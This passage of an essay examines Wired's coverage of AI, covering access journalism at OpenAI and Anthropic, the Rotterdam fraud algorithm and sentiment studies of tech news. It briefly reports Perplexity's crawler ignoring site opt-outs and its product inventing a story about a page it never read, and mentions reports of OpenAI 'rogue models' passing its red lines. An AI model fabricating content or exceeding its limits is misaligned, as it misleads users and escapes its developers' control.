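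Simonite looked for a motive in Google's business. An employee who knew the review process told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to Google's search and advertising businesses, a remark that HOLO's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) highlighted. One unnamed employee's remark can't establish why Google acted, but it points to a general problem, which is that a company can stop funding or publishing research into the harms of its own products.

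The Rotterdam investigation of March 2023 had better evidence, because the reporters obtained the system itself. Wired and Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent six months investigating a program that the consultancy Accenture had built for the Dutch city to find welfare fraud. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, explains that the program turned hundreds of details about each recipient, including address, mental health history and hobbies, into a fraud risk score. Recipients didn't know how their scores were calculated. City officials had accidentally sent the reporters key information, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023), and most cities disclose less.

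The reporters found that the program discriminated by ethnicity, among other things. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), Mitchell, by now an outside expert, told them it was "essentially random guessing". A program can be nearly useless at finding fraud and still give one group higher scores than another. The reporters also worked with a local newspaper, Vers Beton, to trace people the program had flagged. One was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly.

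On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work helped make modern AI possible. Will Knight reported it for Wired that day under the headline "Runaway AI Is an Extinction Risk, Experts Warn". His article included the views of researchers who thought such alarm distracted from bias and disinformation.

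That was fair reporting, but it was one day's news, while the welfare algorithm got a four-part series. The difference may come partly from what Wired's editors cared about, and surely comes partly from how investigative reporters work. They need documents, code and people who have been harmed. Reporters could find all of these in Rotterdam, but none for an extinction that hasn't happened.

### What Levy got by being let in

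Steven Levy wrote Wired's longest articles about OpenAI and Anthropic since Drummond took over, and both companies gave him inside access. "What OpenAI Really Wants," the October 2023 cover story, appeared online weeks after Drummond started, so it is weak evidence of her preferences.

Levy spent time with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the year Altman toured the world to meet political leaders, and talked to researchers in the office café. OpenAI's mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at any mental task, and to make it safe. Levy wrote that the researchers seemed more excited about building AGI than about making it safe. He pressed Altman on how OpenAI would know when it had built AGI, and printed Altman's answers, which Levy described as "vague by his own admission" in C_NCENTRATE's *North Star interview Steven Levy*.

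In the same interview Levy said that some people at OpenAI and other labs thought there was a real chance that AGI would wipe everyone out, but had "decided unilaterally that it's worth the risk". He also relayed OpenAI's argument that it tested each new model more than the last and that releasing models to the public was a good way to discover their weaknesses. "But of course there are no guarantees," he added.

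The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, called Levy's article wonderful, mostly for its account of how Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever came to realize what language models could do. Its writer concluded that OpenAI's critics could never really understand people who had lived through such a discovery, though he insisted that this didn't excuse the company for breaking earlier commitments. His response shows both the value of Levy's access and the trouble with it. The article let him see the company through its employees' eyes, and he came away thinking that outside criticism was only "somewhat helpful".

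Levy's profile of Anthropic followed on 28 March 2025. Its headline, "If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born", was in keeping with Rossetto's optimism about technology. Levy sat in on meetings and interviewed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. The profile covers the founders' split from OpenAI and the work of Amanda Askell, a philosopher who looks after the personality of Claude, the company's AI model. *WIRED coverage of Anthropic's ambitions*, a set of notes on the article by the blogger jsr6720, reports that Askell had concluded an AI should be flexible and shouldn't seem morally rigid. Levy hadn't planned to make Claude a theme, but he noticed in the meetings that the staff kept bringing it up and treated it almost as a colleague.

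He explained how he dealt with AI companies to the *Columbia Journalism Review* that May. The labs, he said, were "involved in something pretty scary", and it was in their interest to let a journalist in, "somewhat". If a company gave him access, he gave it a fair hearing and told it where the story was going, but he also talked to its critics. He wanted to record how these people work, so that readers on any side could use the details, rather than write "a giant editorial attacking the sector". As for hype, he thought anyone who used a language model could see it was a big deal without a publicist's help.

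This is a reasonable defense, and Levy could support it with an example. When Microsoft invited him in for a story about its recovery, he asked for interviews about its treatment of Slack, a competitor, and about other conduct that American regulators were examining. The word "somewhat" is the weak part of the defense, because Anthropic chose which meetings Levy saw. He could report that its staff talk about safety constantly and seem to mean it, but he couldn't tell from this whether the company would delay a profitable model because of a danger.

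The terms of access can also get worse. Facebook once gave Levy extraordinary access for a book, then told him that he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get such access again. Levy said Zuckerberg has since found that he can reach the public through podcasters who don't press him.

### Reporting without an invitation

"Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI", published a week before the Anthropic profile, was closer to the Facebook investigation. Paresh Dave and Arielle Pardes interviewed more than 50 current and former Google employees, including Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the Gemini app, who spoke on the record. The article covers Google as a whole, including Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

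Google gave one team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Hsiao wanted "quality over speed, but fast". An advertisement for the resulting chatbot, Bard, contained a wrong answer, which Hsiao called "an innocent mistake". A year later, Bard's successor generated images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google took about six months to bring the feature back, according to Quartz. Going too fast led to errors and embarrassment in these episodes, but they don't show whether a race between labs might make a catastrophe more likely.

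In June 2024, Wired published "Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine", an investigation that Dhruv Mehrotra and Tim Marchman carried out without access to the company. Perplexity is a startup whose product searches the web and summarizes what it finds. Website owners can post a file to ask automated programs to stay away, and Condé Nast had done this for Perplexity's program. Following up a finding by the developer Robb Knight, the reporters studied server records and found that a machine apparently belonging to Perplexity, at an address the company didn't disclose, had visited Condé Nast's sites hundreds of times in three months.

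Wired's reporters also made a web page with one sentence on it, which said that the writer was a Wired reporter, and asked Perplexity to summarize the page. It produced a story about a girl named Amelia who follows glowing mushrooms through a magical forest. The page's records showed that Perplexity had never tried to open it. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied that Wired misunderstood how Perplexity and the internet work, but he didn't dispute the details.

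Mehrotra and Marchman's article shouldn't rank above Levy's profiles just because it is harsher. They were investigating a public product, whose behavior anyone can test. Levy was trying to learn what the people who run a lab believe and how they behave with one another, which is hard to do from outside. The trade-off between access and criticism is most difficult in coverage of safety, because a lab's promises concern things that happen in private, and reporters usually hear about those from the company or from people who have left it.

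In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing bad news from its economic research, such as findings on how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Simonite had reported a similar complaint at Google four years earlier.

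### "A lot of it was marketing"

Drummond was far more skeptical than Levy about what the labs said. In July 2025, Evan Osnos of *The New Yorker* interviewed her for The New Yorker Radio Hour episode *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America*. He asked how AI companies had gone from warning about the technology to calling it inevitable. She replied that much of the "catastrophizing", though "not all of it", had been marketing, because companies that need billions of dollars want their products to sound powerful, and making them sound frightening does that.

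She advised considering a forecaster's motives by asking whether that person runs an AI company or works for an institution that Microsoft and Google don't fund. She called it "convenient" that Altman had predicted widespread fraud by AI impersonators while overseeing World ID, a project that identifies people by scanning their irises.

This is good advice for a reporter, and the World ID example is strong. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a warning is false. Drummond's own test also weakens her case on extinction, because many of the people most worried about catastrophe have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google shortly before he signed the 2023 statement, and Bengio was a university professor. Drummond did say "not all of it", but she didn't say which warnings she took seriously.

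She was similarly doubtful about jobs. Someone who worked with large technology companies had told her that several had replaced software engineers with AI and got such bad code that they had to pay another firm to fix it. Osnos brought up Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear within five years. Drummond answered that she didn't expect this in the next year or year and a half, which is much easier to defend than saying it won't happen within five. She admitted that even she found it very hard to tell what was happening from marketing.

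Reporters can examine a lab's safety claims without access or guesses about motive by comparing its conduct with its written promises. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI's "rogue models" might have taken the company past its own red lines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a public policy on dangerous abilities, says that if a model reaches the critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Levy's subjects could sincerely tell him that they cared about safety, but outsiders can sometimes see whether a company has broken a written promise like this one.

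### Wired's own dealings with AI

Wired also had to decide whether to use the products of the companies it covered. Lichfield published rules for using generative AI in early March 2023, and Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023) called them the first official policy of the kind its writer had seen from a news outlet. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and the technology site CNET had since published AI-written articles with serious errors and plagiarized passages.

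Wired would not publish text that AI had written or edited, even a few sentences of background on quantum computing. Using such text without saying so would be "tantamount to plagiarism". Staff could ask AI for headlines, social media posts and story ideas, as long as a person made the final choice. Wired also ruled out AI images, partly because of lawsuits and partly because photographers earn their living from sales to the picture libraries that such images would replace.

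Lichfield worried that he had been too conservative until he asked ChatGPT where a reporter should go to study predictive policing. It gave him a plausible list of cities and, when he asked for sources, plausible web addresses that didn't work. "I believe a lot of people are overestimating what it can do," he told Nieman Lab. That judgment looks worse now. His other reasons have held up better, because his concern for the photographers' income and his belief that writers should struggle to find their own words don't depend on how good AI is.

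In August 2024 Condé Nast agreed to let OpenAI show material from Wired and its other magazines in ChatGPT for an undisclosed sum. OpenAI was now paying the employer of reporters who cover it. No published evidence shows that the deal softened Wired's coverage, and the report on OpenAI's economic research came out sixteen months later. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't see which stories editors decide not to pursue.

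Condé Nast and Levy also had interests that conflicted with those of AI companies. The Perplexity investigation looked at how Perplexity took Condé Nast's own articles, and a month later the publisher sent the company a legal demand to stop. Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of books to train AI. He told CJR that he hadn't voted on the lawsuit because he writes about both companies, but he does think they should pay.

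Wired's most embarrassing episode with AI began in May 2025, when it published an article, credited to a freelancer named Margaux Blanchard, about couples who marry inside the video game Minecraft. The editors became suspicious when she wouldn't provide the details Condé Nast needed to pay her in the usual way. They ran the text through two tools that are supposed to detect AI writing, and both classified it as probably written by a person. The editors then investigated the story, decided it was made up, and withdrew it. In August, Wired explained in "How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer" that the article had not had a proper fact-check or a final edit from a senior editor. Lichfield's rules relied on writers to admit that they had used AI, but phoning the people quoted in the article would have been more useful.

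## What studies of the coverage have found

Anyone who wants to show that Wired loves or hates technology can find articles to support the claim. Several researchers have tried to avoid this problem by examining hundreds or thousands of articles, but they have covered only part of Wired's history and have hardly measured its attitude to catastrophic risk.

Most of these studies used content analysis, which means classifying or counting features of many texts by fixed rules. A researcher might decide that an article mentions surveillance if it contains the word "privacy", then have people or a computer apply that rule to every article. If two people apply a rule separately and mostly agree, the rule is clear enough for others to repeat the count, though it may still be a bad rule.

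Sentiment analysis automatically scores a text as positive or negative based on its words. The simplest programs use a list that gives each emotional word a score. If "smart" and "helped" score +2 each, "accuse" scores −2, and all other words score zero, then the sentence "The smart new system helped officials accuse mothers who had done nothing" scores +2. The program would call it positive, though it describes a scandal. Errors of this kind tend to cancel out over thousands of articles if they are random, but not if they all push the scores in the same direction.

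### Wired and three other outlets, 2010 to 2021

In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analyzed 3,098 articles that four outlets published between January 2010 and May 2021. They included an article if it mentioned AI at least twice in the text, or once in the title or summary. They measured tone with a program that calculated how close an article's words were in meaning to a list of positive and negative words.

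| Outlet | Articles | Average tone | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | 701 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Wired | 694 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| The Guardian | 1,249 | −0.02 | 1.01 |
| The New York Times | 454 | −0.15 | 0.85 |

Wired was slightly more positive than the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, but the standard deviations show that scores varied far more within each outlet than between outlets. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Wired article would be more positive than a randomly chosen *Times* article only about 58 percent of the time, and more positive than a *Guardian* article about 53 percent of the time. The average score of all 3,098 articles is close to zero, so a score near zero may mean that an article is typical of this group rather than neutral.

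The articles became more critical over the decade, and references to risks became more common. The number of articles mainly about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. But these trends are for all four outlets combined. The *Guardian* supplied 40 percent of the articles and Wired only 22 percent, so Wired's coverage could have stayed the same while the total changed. The outlets also shared writers. Cade Metz, who wrote Wired's 2016 article on OpenAI, produced close to 200 of the articles, some for Wired and some for the *Times*.

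Nguyen and Hekman searched for four risks and found mentions of biased data in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime or cyberwar in 621, and false information in 279. All four are present harms or malicious uses of AI, so the results don't show how often articles discussed catastrophic risk. An article about human extinction would count as mentioning no risk unless it also used a word such as "privacy" or "racism".

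*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Fast and Horvitz that counted such fears in 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. The study found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as health care. None of the statistical studies that include Wired made a similar count.

### Wired by itself, 2018 to 2023

*Exploring the Relationship between the Coverage of AI in WIRED Magazine* (Moriniello and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies to cover only Wired. Moriniello and colleagues collected 4,265 articles that Wired's website had filed under "artificial intelligence" between January 2018 and April 2023, a period that includes most of Thompson's editorship and nearly all of Lichfield's.

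Moriniello and colleagues scored each article with two programs. AFINN gives words between −5 and +5 points and adds them up. VADER uses a scale from −4 to +4 and also accounts for punctuation, capital letters and modifying words. Both programs rated most articles positive. Over the five years, the average positive score rose and the average negative score became more negative, which they interpreted as a sign of polarization.

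A simpler possible explanation is that articles got longer. Moriniello and colleagues added up the positive points for all of a month's articles and divided by the number of articles, not the number of words. A longer article has room for more praise and more criticism, so greater length alone would raise both scores. Nguyen and Hekman found that the average AI article in their four outlets grew by about 39 percent between 2010 and 2020. Moriniello and colleagues do not report any correction for length.

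Many of the articles also had little to do with AI. A quarter never used "AI" or "artificial intelligence", although most of those used a narrower term such as "machine learning" or "chatbot". Another 29 percent used them only once. In the 20 percent that used them more than four times, the positive and negative scores were stable over the five years. The apparent polarization therefore came from articles in which AI was a minor subject or was referred to by a narrower term. This seriously weakens the claim that Wired's writers' views of AI were becoming more extreme.

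The finding that Wired was mostly positive is also doubtful. Articles scored higher the more often they used the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Moriniello and colleagues suggest that these general terms evoke positive feelings, and that writers are more critical when they go into technical detail. But the word lists used for scoring may count "intelligence" as positive, since it is usually a compliment when it describes a person. If either list does, every mention of "artificial intelligence" adds points, even in a sentence about harm it caused. Moriniello and colleagues do not publish the scores of individual words or say that they removed the phrase before scoring. Rescoring the articles without the phrase would show how much of the positive result remains.

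In *Tech trends*, Echauri (2024) looked for recurring themes in Wired's web articles from 2021 to 2023 about generative AI, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership). He concluded that Wired helped to create hype about all three but also criticized them, and that it gave up the belief, which scholars had long attributed to the magazine, that technology determines where society goes. He called its treatment "heterogeneous, comprehensive, and moderate".

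Echauri's result is close to the middle position between optimists and pessimists that Lichfield said he wanted. It is also easier to believe than an average score, because a reader can recognize an article that is excited and critical at once. But his conclusion covers three technologies together, two of which soon lost most of their appeal, so it is hard to tell what Wired's writers thought of AI in particular.

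### Ten technology outlets, to July 2024

Jain and Ranganathan (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, assembled a much larger collection of 22,230 articles, published between 2006 and July 2024 by ten outlets, including Wired, TechCrunch, The Verge and Gizmodo. They took the articles from each site's AI page and scored their tone with a language model that considers each word in its context. The model estimated the probabilities that each passage was negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers averaged these over each article.

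This method avoids counting "intelligence" as praise every time it appears. But the model learned from about 58 million tweets, so it may misjudge a long magazine article.

The ten outlets were generally more positive than negative. Between 2022 and 2024 the positive and negative shares both rose, so the neutral share fell. These are shares of each article, so longer articles can't explain the change, which makes this better evidence of polarization than Moriniello's. Some of the monthly results are hard to believe, though, because ten newsrooms are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI in three months. The average article was 67 percent positive in April 2024 and more than half negative by July.

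Nguyen and Hekman found Gizmodo the most positive of the four outlets they compared, but Jain and Ranganathan found it more negative than positive. The two studies cover different years and different articles, so Gizmodo's writers may have changed their tone. The two programs might also rate the same article differently. Until someone runs both on the same texts, small differences between outlets, including Wired's small lead over the newspapers, deserve little weight.

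Jain and Ranganathan charted Wired's average tone for the whole period but published no trend for the magazine. Researchers have done the least work on the version of Wired that its critics in the industry complain about. Jain and Ranganathan's collection is the only one of these that goes far into Drummond's editorship, and it ends eleven months after she started, before Wired's reporting on DOGE, its profile of Anthropic and its politics issue. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers part of the time since with 20,581 news headlines about AI from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3 percent were positive and 5.1 percent negative, but it has no separate result for Wired.

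### People who read the archive

None of the statistical studies includes articles from before 2006, so the best evidence for the 1990s comes from scholars who have read the old issues.

Fred Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, attributes Wired's optimism to who wrote for it and whom they knew. According to the Tow Center, he describes how Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand, who had created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, blurred the line between journalism and promoting their own ideas. The Baffler, a magazine of cultural criticism, was harsher in 1994, calling Wired "an aggressive apologist for the new Information capitalism".

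Research on newspapers supports part of Turner's explanation. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), trained readers classified 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles whose sources all had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent emphasized benefits, compared with 12 percent of those in which no source had a stake. The sources may not cause the tone, since reporters who already plan a friendly article may choose friendly sources. Still, a magazine whose editors talked mainly to the people building digital technology would probably have sounded much like Wired.

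Unlike Turner, David Karpf covers all seven editors. In his account, Wired under Rossetto treated business moguls as good and government bureaucrats as bad. Under Heron it became less openly ideological and more like the business press of the boom, with "fawning profiles of some truly insane futuristic ideas". Anderson brought back the optimism with "less junk science". Dadich tried to take politics and social issues seriously but mostly failed.

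Karpf dates the decisive change to Thompson's editorship, when the magazine became confrontational and broke a lot of news about the technology platforms. He writes that it stopped treating Silicon Valley as "the future (complimentary)" and began treating it as "the present (derogatory)". If he is right, Drummond intensified a change that had begun several years before she arrived.

His description of Lichfield's years agrees with Echauri's, but he thinks less of the coverage. He calls it "critical-but-serious" and thinks this approach made it muddled, because some of the subjects did not deserve to be taken seriously. His examples are articles about Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrency), the audio app Clubhouse, and the NFT collection CryptoPunks.

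Karpf's account is valuable because he has read the archive at length, but he is openly partisan. He thinks techno-optimism "has aged like raw milk", so a reader who likes the old Wired could accept his chronology and reach the opposite judgments. More importantly, his account is about Silicon Valley and its companies. Apart from naming "The End of Theory" among Anderson's defining articles, he does not discuss what the magazine expected from AI or whether its writers feared it.

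In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, used an AI model to compare Wired's treatment of AI with its treatment of the early internet. Kelly agreed with him. Mollick's method is unknown, including which articles the model read and what he asked it to look for. If the model relied on its general knowledge, it could have repeated Wired's reputation instead of assessing the articles. Kelly's agreement is some evidence because he remembers the early issues well, but he may not be impartial because he edited them.

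Comparing Wired's early coverage of the internet with its current coverage of AI would be difficult even with a good method. When Wired began writing about the internet, few people used it and many of the companies building it were small. AI now belongs largely to some of the biggest companies in the world, so the magazine might treat the two differently even if its principles had stayed the same. Comparing Wired's coverage of AI in 1995 with its coverage of AI today would keep the subject more consistent.

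### Was it only Wired?

The whole press may have become more critical of AI, in which case Wired's editors had less to do with the magazine's change than people have argued. The best evidence of a general trend is *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis on 14,752 articles from 14 American news outlets and magazines. Paluch found that their tone became more negative by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or about a fifth of a standard deviation over the seven years, which few readers would notice. The decline was similar in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, so politics does not explain it.

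Paluch also counted hopeful and fearful words about the future and found the opposite trend, with hopeful words gaining on fearful ones, mostly in centrist outlets. Reporters can evidently become gloomier about AI's present while writing more hopefully about its future. A single score for "attitude to AI" would hide this difference, at Wired or any other outlet.

Other publications changed at a similar time to Wired. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks was low before 2016 and that they have been a prominent subject since. The *Journal* did not share Wired's editors or its history of techno-optimism, but it had the same events to report on as deep learning moved from laboratories into products.

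Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, offer another explanation, that North American newspapers are negative about most things. They had two language models identify the moral and tone of 8,924 articles about AI from twelve newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. The models judged about 33 percent of the North American AI articles negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. But they judged a higher share of the other North American articles negative, about 41 percent.

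North American newspapers were also 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary moral about AI, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the newspapers' more negative tone. This is not strong evidence that general gloom explains most of the caution. The published instructions tell the models to label how a story represents AI, which is an odd way to measure tone in an article about something else. A model that labels a story as negative about AI is also likely to find a cautionary moral in it. Adjusting for tone may therefore remove some of the concern about AI that Piper and Pearman wanted to measure.

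These studies suggest that Wired would probably have become somewhat more critical of AI under almost any editor. They don't show whether it changed at least as much as other publications. The articles Nguyen and Hekman studied could help answer this, because they are dated and come from both Wired and newspapers, but someone would have to plot the four outlets separately.

Newspaper coverage of catastrophic risk seems to have followed a different course. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of their 208 articles from 2021 and 2022 mentioned AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while more than half mentioned the technology's shortcomings. In *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães and Smit studied three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement of May 2023. They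 found that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change were common in all three.

The two studies used different newspapers and methods, so comparing them can't prove that ChatGPT caused the difference. Wired had covered this danger more than 20 years before the newspaper stories of 2023. It printed Moravec's description of runaway factories in 1995 and put Joy's warning on its cover in 2000.
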